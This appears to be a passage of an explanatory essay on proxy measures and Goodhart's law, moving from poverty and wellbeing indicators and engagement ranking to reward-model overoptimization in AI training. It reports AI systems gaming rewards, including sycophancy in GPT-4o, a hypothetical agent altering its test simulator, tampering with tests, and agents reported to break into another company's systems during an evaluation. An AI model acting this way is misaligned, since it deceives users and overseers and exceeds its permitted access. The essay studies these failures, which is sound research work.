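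When some indicators on a dashboard rise and others fall, readers cannot tell from it whether a country is better off overall. The experts therefore wanted a headline figure as well, but could not agree on one. They describe two possibilities. One adjusts household income up or down according to how unequal the country is, much like the sum at the start of this section. The other also subtracts from income when health, the environment or other conditions fall below a benchmark. This requires estimates of how much income people would give up for each condition. Researchers have good estimates for length of life, but not for most of the rest.

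Governments have not agreed either. In November 2026 the United Nations (2026) announced that talks on a General Assembly resolution were resuming, led by Spain and Malaysia. Some countries want no headline number, some want several, and others want a single index.

The dashboard describes welfare more fully than GDP does, but it is still a subset proxy. The expert group itself warns that numbers cannot capture abuses such as torture and forced disappearance. No government has used the dashboard as a target for long enough to show how well it would work as one. GDP may also keep much of its influence because statisticians publish it every three months, while several of the new indicators arrive two to four years late, so a finance minister who wants to know how the current year is going will still look at GDP.

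### Counting the poor

One of the 31 indicators is the share of people below a poverty line. Suppose the line is 100, three people have incomes of 95, 90 and 40, and an official has 15 to give away. The official can cut the number of poor people from three to one by giving 5 to the first person and 10 to the second, which raises both incomes to 100. Giving all 15 to the poorest person would leave the number at three.

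A larger budget does not necessarily help the poorest. In an example from the World Bank textbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, the poverty line is $1,100 and an official has $1,000 to spend. Lifting the two people nearest the line out of poverty costs $400. The remaining $600 is not enough to lift either of the other two, so an official who cares only about the number of people below the line has no reason to spend it.

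An alternative is to add up how far each poor person falls below the line. In the example with three people, the total drops from 75 to 60 however the official divides the 15, so this measure gives the official no reason either to neglect the poorest or to help them first.

Sen went further in *Poverty* (1976). His index gives each person's shortfall a weight according to rank, from 1 for the least poor up to q for the poorest of q poor people:

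Sen's index = 2 / ((q + 1) × n × z) × sum of (weight × shortfall)

where n is the whole population and z is the poverty line. Foster, Greer and Thorbecke proposed a different family of measures in 1984, and look back on its influence in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (2010). It averages the shortfalls after raising each to a power:

P = (1/n) × sum of ((z − income) / z)^α

With α = 0, this is the share of people who are poor, and with α = 1, it is the average shortfall. With α = 2, a shortfall twice as large counts four times as much. The table applies each measure to the three people, treating them as the whole population.

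| | Before | Lift the two nearest the line | Give 15 to the poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 95, 90, 40 | 100, 100, 40 | 95, 90, 55 |
| Number of poor people | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total shortfall | 75 | 60 | 60 |
| Sen's index | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| P with α = 2 | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.072 |

Squaring the shortfalls removes the incentive, since helping the poorest person cuts P by 42 per cent and lifting the other two cuts it by only 3 per cent. Sen's index also gives more weight to the poorest, but the incentive remains here because the index depends on how many people are poor as well. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, worked out the best way to spend a fixed budget under each of the usual measures. It was generally best to give everything to the poorest or everything to the richest of the poor. A mixture was sometimes best, but only under Sen's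 index.

Favouring people near the poverty line may not always be wrong. Adam Smith observed that a labourer of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, and someone who can almost afford the shirt still has to go without it. *Discontinuous losses from poverty, generalized P-alpha measures, and optimal transfers* (Bourguignon and Fields, 1997) allows for this with measures that add a fixed loss for being poor to a loss that grows with the shortfall from the line.

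For the same three people, we can add a fixed loss, d, to each poor person's squared shortfall. If d is below 0.045, the official should give all 15 to the poorest person. If d is between 0.045 and 0.10, the best plan is to lift the person on 95 and give the remaining 10 to the poorest. Above 0.10, the official should lift two people and leave the third with nothing, as the simple count implies. A d of 0.10 means that being poor at all is as bad as the extra hardship of living on about 68 instead of 100. Anyone who thinks this value is too high has a reason to reject the count, though others may have a reason to keep it.

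The number of poor people is a clear and useful description, provided that nobody mistakes it for the depth of poverty. The case against using it as a target rests more on argument than on evidence, since these results show what an official would do if they knew everyone's income and cared only about the count. With a budget, that official would fail to help the poorest but would make nobody poorer. An official with no budget could do harm by taking 15 from the person on 40 and giving it to the other two. The number of poor people would again fall from three to one, but the poorest would be left with 25.

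### Life satisfaction and the wellbeing-year

Another of the 31 indicators comes from asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. This lets people weigh health against money for themselves. According to the United Nations, the UK tracks 59 indicators of wellbeing through the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending. The Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) also explains how to put a price on life satisfaction. Its unit is the wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, which is a change of one point for one person for one year:

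wellbeing-years = people affected × average change in points × years

Suppose a befriending service for 500 lonely people would raise their life satisfaction by 0.4 points for two years, a total of 400 wellbeing-years. The guidance values each wellbeing-year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, so the service would be worth about £5.2 million, with a range from £4 million to £6.4 million. If it cost £3 million, its benefits would exceed its cost at every value in the range. The lower value comes from what the Treasury already pays for a year of good health, and the upper value from how much extra income it takes to raise life satisfaction by a point.

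Valuing a programme that saves lives also requires a judgement about which point on the satisfaction scale is no better than being dead. Suppose the programme adds ten years of life for people whose satisfaction is 7. If that point is 0, the programme adds 70 wellbeing-years, but if it is 2, the programme adds only 50. The choice therefore determines whether the programme ranks above or below a rival worth 60 either way.

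A more basic worry is that the answers themselves may not be comparable. Two people with equally good lives may answer 7 and 9 because one of them reserves 10 for perfection. The steps on the scale may also differ in size. Suppose everyone in one town answers 7, while half of another town answers 5 and the other half answers 8. The first town has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. But if the step from 7 to 8 is as large as three of the lower steps, an 8 is worth 10 on an even scale, and the second town has the higher average, 7.5 against 7.

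Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, showed that plausible stretching of the scale could reverse the standard result in each of nine prominent areas of happiness research. They did not establish how people actually use the scale. To study that, Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, gave about 3,350 online workers questions that should have the same answer for everyone. People's ratings still differed substantially, and the differences were related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for these differences changed some findings about well-being but not others.

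People may also change how they use the scale as their lives improve. Average reported happiness in the United States barely rose over the second half of the twentieth century, although incomes grew greatly. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2025) compared people's current ratings with how they rated their own past. After correcting for changes in how people use the scale, they estimate that Americans' well-being rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, roughly in step with GDP. If they are right, the uncorrected ratings missed nearly all of the improvement. But the correction relies on memory, and people who like to think they have made progress may remember the past as worse than it was.

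The best defence of the scale is that people's answers predict what they do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) uses about 700,000 observations of people in three countries over several decades. People who gave lower ratings to their job, partner or neighbourhood were more likely to leave it later, and the relationship was fairly close to a straight line. This counts against the steps on the scale being very unequal. If the step from 7 to 8 were three times the size of the others, we would expect it to make about three times as much difference to behaviour. The finding is weaker evidence on whether a 7 in 2020 means the same as a 7 in 1960.

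Appraisals often compare similar people with and without a programme, so stable differences in how they use the scale should average out. It is harder to correct for a programme that changes people's standards. If a training course improves someone's life by one point but also introduces them to people with better jobs, they may report a gain of only 0.4 points.

Life satisfaction is a useful description of welfare, most reliable for similar people over short periods. The Treasury uses it mainly to select projects. A department that picks the project with the highest estimate should expect it to fall somewhat short of that estimate, for the same reason as a family that picks the top-scoring school. Paying officials to raise the average answer would be riskier, because they could do so by lowering people's expectations or asking at a better moment. Researchers have not yet shown that this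 incentive is riskier.

### Engagement and what users want

Social media companies observe their users' engagement, meaning what people click, share and reply to and how long they stay, but seldom ask how satisfied they are. Many rank posts by the engagement they expect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

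In their model each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side's view is what counts as welfare. The user looks at one item after another. After each, there is a probability q that the considered side still has something to gain from continuing. There is also a probability p that the item grips the impulsive side, and then the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere, then

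expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each covers the part of the visit that the considered side wants, and the second covers the time when the user is unable to stop. If expected welfare is negative, the considered side foresees this, and the user stays away.

Take q = 0.9, v = 1.3 and W = 1, and suppose the company makes its posts steadily harder to put down.

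| Chance that a post grips the user (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Engagement is highest at the point where the user gets nothing out of the visit, and one step later the user quits. The company could instead have reached 13 items by making posts that stay interesting for longer, with q at about 0.92 and p still at 0, and welfare would then have been 3.9. Even a company that cared only about its users' good could not distinguish these two cases by the length of the visit alone.

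Gripping posts can increase welfare, because people often enjoy what grips them. More engagement is therefore a good sign up to a point, after which it becomes a bad one. If v = 1.3 + 0.4p, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the visit from 10 items to 11 and increases welfare from 3 to 4. Continuing to the maximum, at p = 0.87, lengthens the visit to about 16.5 items but reduces welfare to zero.

The model assumes that users can predict how a visit will go, so their welfare never falls below zero. People who keep underestimating how long they will scroll could end up below zero. The model also assumes that a user's considered side is right about what is good for them. Somebody who values an hour of idle fun for its own sake will disagree with that, however well welfare is measured.

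*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the top ten posts that the site's ranking would have shown each of them, and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The users rated the posts in random order, without knowing which list each had come from. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the posts the site chose differed from the most recent ones.

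| Users' judgement | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author is angry | +0.47 |
| Author is angry (political posts only) | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Post made me angry | +0.27 |
| Post made me happy | +0.12 |
| Feeling towards my political opponents | −0.17 |
| I want to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| I want to see posts like this (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site than a simple list of recent posts did. Users valued the posts it chose only slightly more overall, and they valued the political posts it chose less than what they would have seen without the ranking. This is the clearest evidence of harm for any of the four measures in this section, though the effect is small and concerns only users' immediate reactions.

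On lasting harm, Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on how they felt about political opponents. Those experiments could not show whether people write angrier posts because the ranking favours them. If they do, the list of recent posts was already angrier than it would otherwise have been, so comparing the ranked feed with it understates the ranking's effect. The participants in Milli and colleagues' own study were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

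When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty posts by what that user wanted to see, anger and hostility fell. This was mostly because the new list left out posts by political opponents and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A person may be content with such a feed. Whether it is good for them, or for the people they vote against, is again a disagreement about the outcome. Checking whether users come back doesn't help, because staying on a site is a proxy here, just as it was for job matching.

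## What happens as the optimiser gets stronger?

A ministry can put only limited pressure on schools to raise marks, and nobody can measure that pressure exactly. AI developers can optimise a proxy much harder and measure how hard they are optimising it, so their experiments can track the outcome at each level of optimisation.

For a language model, the proxy is often a reward model. People read pairs of answers and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then either search for answers that the reward model scores highly, as in best-of-n sampling, or use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write such answers.

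### Measuring the pressure

In best-of-n sampling, the number of answers searched, n, is a natural measure of pressure. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so researchers measure how far its behaviour has moved from where it started. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln(chance of the answer after training / chance of the answer before training)

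The KL divergence is an average over answers from the trained model, measured in nats. Suppose a model writes a short answer 90 per cent of the time and a long one 10 per cent, and training makes the two equally likely. The KL divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats.

Best-of-n sampling also moves behaviour away from the starting point, by ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. The distance is 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats, so developers who want to optimise harder usually turn to reinforcement learning. On tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the outcome began to get worse.

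KL divergence is a poor guide for comparing methods. Switching from American to British spelling would give a model a large KL divergence from its original version without making its answers better or worse, while a change that produced only a small divergence could greatly affect their quality.

### A score that rises and then falls

Tracking the outcome at every level of optimisation pressure would normally mean paying people to judge a huge number of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used most of these choices to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against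 these smaller proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

As the pressure increased, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting score is 0, the curves are roughly

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. The table shows the best-of-n formula with the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

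| Answers searched | KL (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Searching more than 147 answers wastes effort and gives up some of the gain, but the result is still better than no search until the number passes 24 million. Under the best-of-n formula, the score always returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and for reinforcement learning it does so at about 7.4 times. A falling score is therefore a reason to stop, but it doesn't prove that the optimisation has done harm overall.

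Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000, which is much better evidence for the formula than fitting it afterwards would have been. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach the peak gold score and to fall from it. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than KL divergence.

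With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times instead of once did not improve it.

These results date from 2022 and come from models that are small by today's standards, and no person judged the outcome. The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, so they may have shared blind spots that a human judge would not have, which would make the proxies look safer than they were. People's judgements can also differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it was not.

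### Leaving the range of the comparisons

If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed error, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, by a fraction k of the proxy's gain, as in the school example. The fall must therefore have another cause, and Gao and colleagues think it is mainly what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure. A strong search finds answers unlike any that the judges compared, and the relationship between proxy and outcome no longer holds for those answers.

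*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Choosing basketball players by height alone is a regressional failure because height is an imperfect guide to ability, but selectors can allow for that. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

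Suppose the quality of an answer L hundred words long is 6L − L², and people have compared only answers of 50 to 150 words. A reward model might fit a straight line, 4L + 0.75.

| Length in words | Score from the line | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 150 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| 300 | 12.75 | 9.00 |
| 500 | 20.75 | 5.00 |
| 600 | 24.75 | 0.00 |

Within the range that people compared, the line is off by at most a quarter of a point, an error that would be easy to miss if their ratings were even slightly noisy. A model that starts with 100-word answers improves them by lengthening them to 300 words. At 500 words the answers are no better than they were at 100, and beyond that they are worse, while the score keeps rising.

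Best-of-n sampling can make any answer at most n times as likely as before. If the starting model gives a 600-word answer once in a million times, the best of 100 samples will be that long at most once in 10,000 times. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and can turn an answer the model almost never gave into its usual one.

Gao and colleagues inferred the cause of the fall but did not test it separately. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems show that errors that have heavy tails or depend on the outcome could also produce a fall.

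### Later tests of the curve

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same kind of decline in some newer training methods, even though these learn directly from people's comparisons and have no separate reward model to over-optimise. They measured how often GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the trained model's answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the results are better evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for one exact formula.

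Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of pressure depends on the amount of data. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If people have made M comparisons, a share p of all answers is relevant to a given question, and K is the KL divergence allowed, then

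greatest average gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

When p = 0.01 and there are 1,000 comparisons, the gain cannot exceed about 2.5 standard deviations, however hard anyone optimises. The limit rises to 3.9 with 100,000 comparisons and 4.9 with 10 million. At 100,000 comparisons, allowing more than 7.6 nats does not raise the limit.

To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the best gain from searches of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain and a curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the test could not distinguish between these two curves. A straight line in M explained only 57.1 per cent. The main finding, that returns to extra data diminish very fast, also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

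The theorem limits how much the outcome can improve but does not predict that it will fall. In the proof, the proxy is each answer's expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody has compared with anything gets an average score. Maximising such a proxy harder cannot lower the expected outcome. A real reward model does not default to an average score and may rate an unfamiliar answer very highly because it is long or confident. The fall in the experiments therefore seems to come from how reward models score answers they have little data on, rather than from the lack of data itself.

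Like Gao and colleagues, both later teams used a model as the judge, so it is still uncertain how well the curves describe human judgement.

### Sudden changes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the system's ability instead of the KL divergence. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy. In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

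In one traffic task, self-driving cars had to join a busy motorway. The true aim was a short average journey time, but the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stay stopped on the slip road.

Stopping a car on the slip road can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road, and each has 30 kilometres to go. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 90 km/h and take 20 minutes. If it stops, the others travel at 100 km/h and take 18 minutes. Average speed rises from 90 to about 95 km/h, even counting the stationary car. But the stopped car never arrives if it never merges, and if its journey takes more than an hour, the average journey time is longer than if it had merged straight away.

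Someone watching only the small networks would have had little warning, because the larger ones behaved in a qualitatively different way. The proxy and the true reward were also positively correlated in most of the cases that went wrong. The exception was the motorway case, where the correlation was negative, so a check on the trained system would have revealed the problem.

Greater ability did not always lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they scored higher on both rewards. A few agents, however, found a bug that let them sit still at the start.

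Whether some of these results count as failures depends on the outcome chosen. In the insulin task, larger networks did better on the proxy, which was the patient's health risk. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the treatment cost more, and they had taken low cost to be a poorer patient's true aim. Someone who cared most about health would call the same result a success.

Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of ability. In another version of Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward in a traffic task, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the pandemic task. When a more able system gets a lower true reward than a less able one, that doesn't show that it did worse than no training.

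### Running into a wall

The outcome can fall even if its relationship to the proxy never changes. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this with geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). To calculate an agent's expected reward in the problems they study, they multiply the reward for each action in each situation by how often the agent takes that action there, then add the results. These frequencies serve as coordinates, so each way of behaving is a point. The possible points fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in which the agent can move.

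For example, a household robot might have three hours a day to divide between tidying and vacuuming. Its owner cares only about tidying, so the outcome is the number of hours spent tidying, but the proxy gives one point for an hour of tidying and two for an hour of vacuuming. The robot starts idle, and training follows the steepest route up the proxy, adding two hours of vacuuming for each hour of tidying. The robot's time runs out at one hour of tidying and two of vacuuming, when the proxy is 5 and the outcome is 1. The only way to raise the proxy further is to replace tidying with vacuuming, which takes the proxy to 6 and the outcome back to 0.

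The angle between the two rewards determines whether the outcome keeps rising once the robot runs out of time. In this example, the angle is 63 degrees. If the proxy gave only half a point for vacuuming, the angle would be 27 degrees. The robot would then run out of time after two hours of tidying and one of vacuuming. After that, it would replace vacuuming with tidying, and the outcome would keep rising to 3.

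Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this competition under a shared limit, which can happen even when the optimiser gives only familiar answers. Reaching one limit may do no damage, but strong optimisation usually reaches several, and the outcome may fall each time the optimiser changes direction.

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of settings in small artificial worlds, such as grids. The outcome rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. They generated the rewards at random and counted a fall of any size, so the figure shows the pattern is common in such worlds but is not an estimate of how often commercial training goes wrong.

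They also worked out when to stop. Suppose a developer is confident that the angle between proxy and outcome is at most θ. Training should then end when

gain in the proxy per unit of distance < sin θ × steepest possible gain

With the first robot, the steepest gain is 2.24 and the threshold is 2.0. The proxy gains only 0.71 along the wall, which is below the threshold, so training stops at the wall, where the outcome is highest. With the second robot, the threshold is 0.50 and the gain along the wall is 0.35, so training stops there too. Stopping there is a mistake in hindsight, because the outcome stays at 2 when it could have reached 3.

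The rule has to be this cautious because a less cautious one would let some other outcome within the same angle fall. In the experiments it prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. If the true angle is larger than θ, the rule no longer guarantees that the outcome won't fall.

### How much information does a safe proxy need?

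In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an extremely strong optimiser, an agent that knows what every plan would lead to and chooses the one whose results score highest on a proxy its designers fixed in advance. They ask how much the proxy must convey about people's wishes before maximising it is safe.

Marklund and colleagues compare a robot with random, untrained controls to a highly capable robot that maximises a random score. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second would rearrange the world to raise its score, which could be disastrous. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a chosen threshold between the values of these two outcomes. The threshold can be as high as the value of the harmless outcome, so their "catastrophe" can include any result worse than the starting state.

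Their main theorem states that an agent can stay above the threshold only if

information in the proxy ≥ D / p

Here p is the agent's chance of bringing about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D measures how far the threshold lies above what a random proxy would achieve. If the threshold is 0.5 and a random proxy achieves about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in 1,000, the proxy then needs at least 2,300 bits of information about what people want. If p is one in a billion, it needs at least 2.3 billion bits. One comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit.

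The division by p arises because designers don't know what the agent will be able to achieve. Describing one good outcome doesn't help if the agent can't achieve it. The proxy has to correctly rank a long list of roughly 1/p alternatives, so that the highest-scoring outcome the agent can achieve is a good one.

Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a proxy based on the number of outages and simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every such trick beforehand.

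The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is unrealistic because someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the result to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value. The number p then becomes the chance of reaching at least one member of a group. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

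The result depends heavily on that last step. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If either all of them are attainable or none are, p stays at one in a million and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. If their chances are independent, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and the requirement falls to under 4 bits. The real world is presumably between these extremes, but nobody has measured where.

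The theorem also assumes that how easy an outcome is to reach is unrelated to how good it is. But people deliberately make disasters harder to cause than ordinary outcomes, for example with circuit breakers and locked control rooms.

The information also doesn't all have to come from new comparisons. A reward model is often built on a language model already trained on a great deal of writing about what people like and fear, and 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger requirement for their software agent, millions or billions of terabytes, because they suppose that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes. They claim that their results apply to any objective produced by current industrial methods. This is formally true as far as the origin of the proxy is concerned, but whether the information requirement is prohibitive depends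 on numbers like these.

In the theoretical model, designers give the agent information only once, before it starts work. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that kept learning from people while it worked would need less information at the start. They also point out that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the AI model, so it may not be maximising anything when people use it.

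### Why less ability can do better

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the equally promising starting plans turn out better than others, then optimising some proxy to a limited degree beats the harmless starting point, no matter how little information the designers can supply.

In a small example, an agent starts by picking at random from 100 plans. Of these, 89 achieve nothing and score 0 on the proxy. Ten are helpful, with a true value of 1 and a score of 1. The last is disastrous, with a true value of −1, but wrongly scores 1.5. Under optimisation pressure λ, the agent chooses each plan with probability proportional to e^(λ × score).

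| Pressure (λ) | Average score | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.24 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 1.47 | −0.87 |

Mild optimisation pressure helps because there are ten good plans for every disastrous one. Strong pressure does harm because it selects the plan with the highest score, which is disastrous, even though such plans are rarer.

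The law shows that a suitable level exists but not how to find it, and the improvement it guarantees may be tiny. In the example, the best level depends on how many disastrous plans there are and how much the proxy overrates them. Designers who knew both could correct the proxy instead.

### What happens in current training

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

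This is good evidence that approval can be a misleading proxy for help, but weaker evidence about how much damage the new reward did, because OpenAI changed several things at once, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The company also tested new versions on small groups of users, partly by counting the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the tests were unlikely to catch a model that had learned to please users.

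In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on legal questions using a deliberately bad proxy, which rewarded citations, legal jargon and length whether or not the answer was right. The proxy score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the share of yes-or-no questions the model answered correctly fell from 50 per cent to 7.2 per cent.

The model had mostly stopped answering, with the share of responses containing a proper yes or no falling from 90 per cent to 10.9 per cent. On the 35 or so questions it did answer, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent before, so it may not have become worse at law. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long, and the reward encouraged the model to fill that space before it reached the final line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing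 itself or had run out of room. The harm was clear either way, but the proxy had never measured correctness.

Developers can also over-optimise a safety test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Training directly on cases like those in a test raised the model's score on that test but did not improve its results in separate audits, though the audits did not show that its behaviour had got worse. Similarly, in Kentucky, scores on the rewarded test rose much faster than scores on the federal one.

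Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation of such failures in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Human aims have many parts, and a reward compresses them into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. For example, a program that checks only the final line may give a sound proof and an invented one the same score. Strong optimisation then finds whichever high-scoring behaviour is easiest to produce.

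The survey sorts the results into four levels. A model may exaggerate surface features such as length, take shortcuts in its reasoning, exploit the judge's weaknesses, or tamper with the tests and records. Wang and colleagues present these as successive stages as models become more capable. The categories are useful, but the order is less certain, because a model can rewrite a test only if somebody has given it access to the files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluators were scoring them.

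### Does ability help a system see what people meant?

A more capable AI system might be able to tell what its designers wanted despite a flawed proxy, just as a good builder can often tell what a client wanted from a badly drawn plan. Greater capability would then reduce the problem as well as add to it.

The most encouraging evidence comes from enlarging the reward model, which acts as the judge. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models learned from the same comparisons as the smaller ones, but their scores remained more reliable under optimisation, apparently because they had captured more of what determines the gold model's scores. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters had little effect. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy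 and gold scores was nearly the same. The researchers tested only those two sizes of language model.

Rafailov and colleagues found that less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. This suggests that greater capability can help prevent at least the crudest mistakes.

Pan and colleagues' results are only weak evidence for the other side, because their networks were never trained on text about commuters or patients. A network trained only on the positions of cars and a reward for speed cannot learn that people want to get home.

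There is some evidence that language models can apply what they have learned about people's values in new situations. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the training was quite unlike the test. None of these studies asked models of different abilities what their designers had wanted and then checked whether the models did it.

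A system may also know what people want without doing it. A pupil may understand that the teacher wants them to love history and still revise only what will be in the exam. The skill that lets a system infer its designers' wishes also lets it infer how they will score it. When following those wishes and scoring well require the same behaviour, training strengthens both, but when they conflict, training on the score strengthens the higher-scoring behaviour, even if the system understands the difference.

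## What narrows the gap?

Every remedy for a flawed proxy needs some knowledge that the proxy doesn't supply. That knowledge may be a record of how earlier cases turned out, a sample of ordinary behaviour, or just a sense of whether things are getting worse.

### Predicting a late outcome from early measurements

A government that starts a job training programme may want to know whether it will keep people in work for nine years. It has to decide sooner than that whether to expand the programme, but it may have long records of people elsewhere. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine such records with a short trial, which shows who received the training and how they fared in the first months. The method has three steps:

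1. In the long records, work out how the early measurements predict the outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the trial.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's average.

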